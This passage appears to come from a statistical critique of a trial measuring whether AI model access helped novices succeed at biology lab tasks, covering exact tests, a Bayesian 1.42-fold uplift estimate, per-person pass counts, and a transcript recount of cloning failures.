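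An exact test would count everyone who left without succeeding as having taken the full time, then compare the averages across redraws. This would measure something slightly different, because leaving early would count as slowness. Even so, the time-to-success result is for a single task, chosen from several tasks and kinds of outcome, so it is more a promising lead than an established effect. For the three core tasks together, the arms differed by only 0.1 days.

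Adjusting for ability could also have made these tests more powerful. Prior biology experience hardly predicted success at cell culture, so adjusting for it would have done little. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success much better, and the odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score. But the researchers gave that test at the end of the study, and only 127 people took it. A score from before the assignment would have been safe to use and might have added useful power.

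### A 1.42-fold improvement?

The best-known estimate from the trial is Bayesian. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a model to the passes and failures on all five tasks. The model includes a skill level for each person and assumes that the effects of AI access on the five tasks are related, so the results on each task inform the estimates for the others. For a new, "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any improvement is 85.5%.

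For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's summary gives this range as the best estimate of uplift for the average novice. Yet the AI arm's actual completion rate was 0.79 times the internet arm's. One figure is above 1 and the other below because the exact test uses only the nine people who completed the core tasks, while the model also uses results from cell culture, virus production and the two non-core tasks, where the AI arm did better.

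Borrowing of this kind is sensible when nine completions provide so little information, but it assumes that the effect of help on one task is evidence of its effect on another. The data offer little support for that assumption. The researchers compared models by how well they predict results left out of the fit, and the version with related task effects scored −309.0, only slightly better than the −310.8 for the version without them. Models that ignored differences in skill between people did far worse, scoring below −362, so the data show clearly that people differ in skill.

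A simpler way to combine the tasks is to count how many each person passed. The AI arm's 77 members passed 150 tasks, an average of 1.95 each, and the internet arm's 76 passed 129, an average of 1.70. Running the randomization test on that difference requires each person's count, because the p-value depends on how often the same people passed several tasks. The one-sided p-value would be about 0.04 if success on one task were unrelated to success on another, and about 0.11 if every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.3.

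That range agrees fairly well with the Bayesian model's 85.5%. Both suggest a modest benefit, but neither is strong evidence of one. The count's p-value would be exact without any assumption about how skill or task effects vary, but the count gives micropipetting the same weight as virus production and does not estimate uplift on a new task. A future trial could prespecify either method as its main analysis.

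### What the transcripts add

The weak result on cloning led Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, to investigate whether people in the AI arm had failed for lack of manual skill or because the models gave them bad advice. They published their analysis in November 2026. An early step of the task, choosing which pieces of DNA to join, requires no laboratory work, so a model could in principle do all of it.

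By the trial's own records, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded in the end, which seemed to put most of the failures at the laboratory bench. But the records counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces among several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked people's notebooks to see what they had actually used in their last attempt:

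| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On these figures, 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Bad plans therefore explain a large share of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions. The researchers expect future trials to show more uplift.

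The 41% is not an estimate of uplift, because the 29 people selected themselves through choices they made after assignment. They may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have raised the others to the same rate. The recount also covers only the AI arm, with no matching figure for people who planned with the internet alone.

The graded results are open to doubt on one of the 22 steps, "requested the correct materials". In the AI arm, 23 of the 56 people credited with this step went on to use the wrong pieces. If using the models led people to request a wide selection, the AI arm's lead on the step may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Someone who does not know the assignments should recode the step from the notebooks in both arms before anyone runs a randomization test on the steps.
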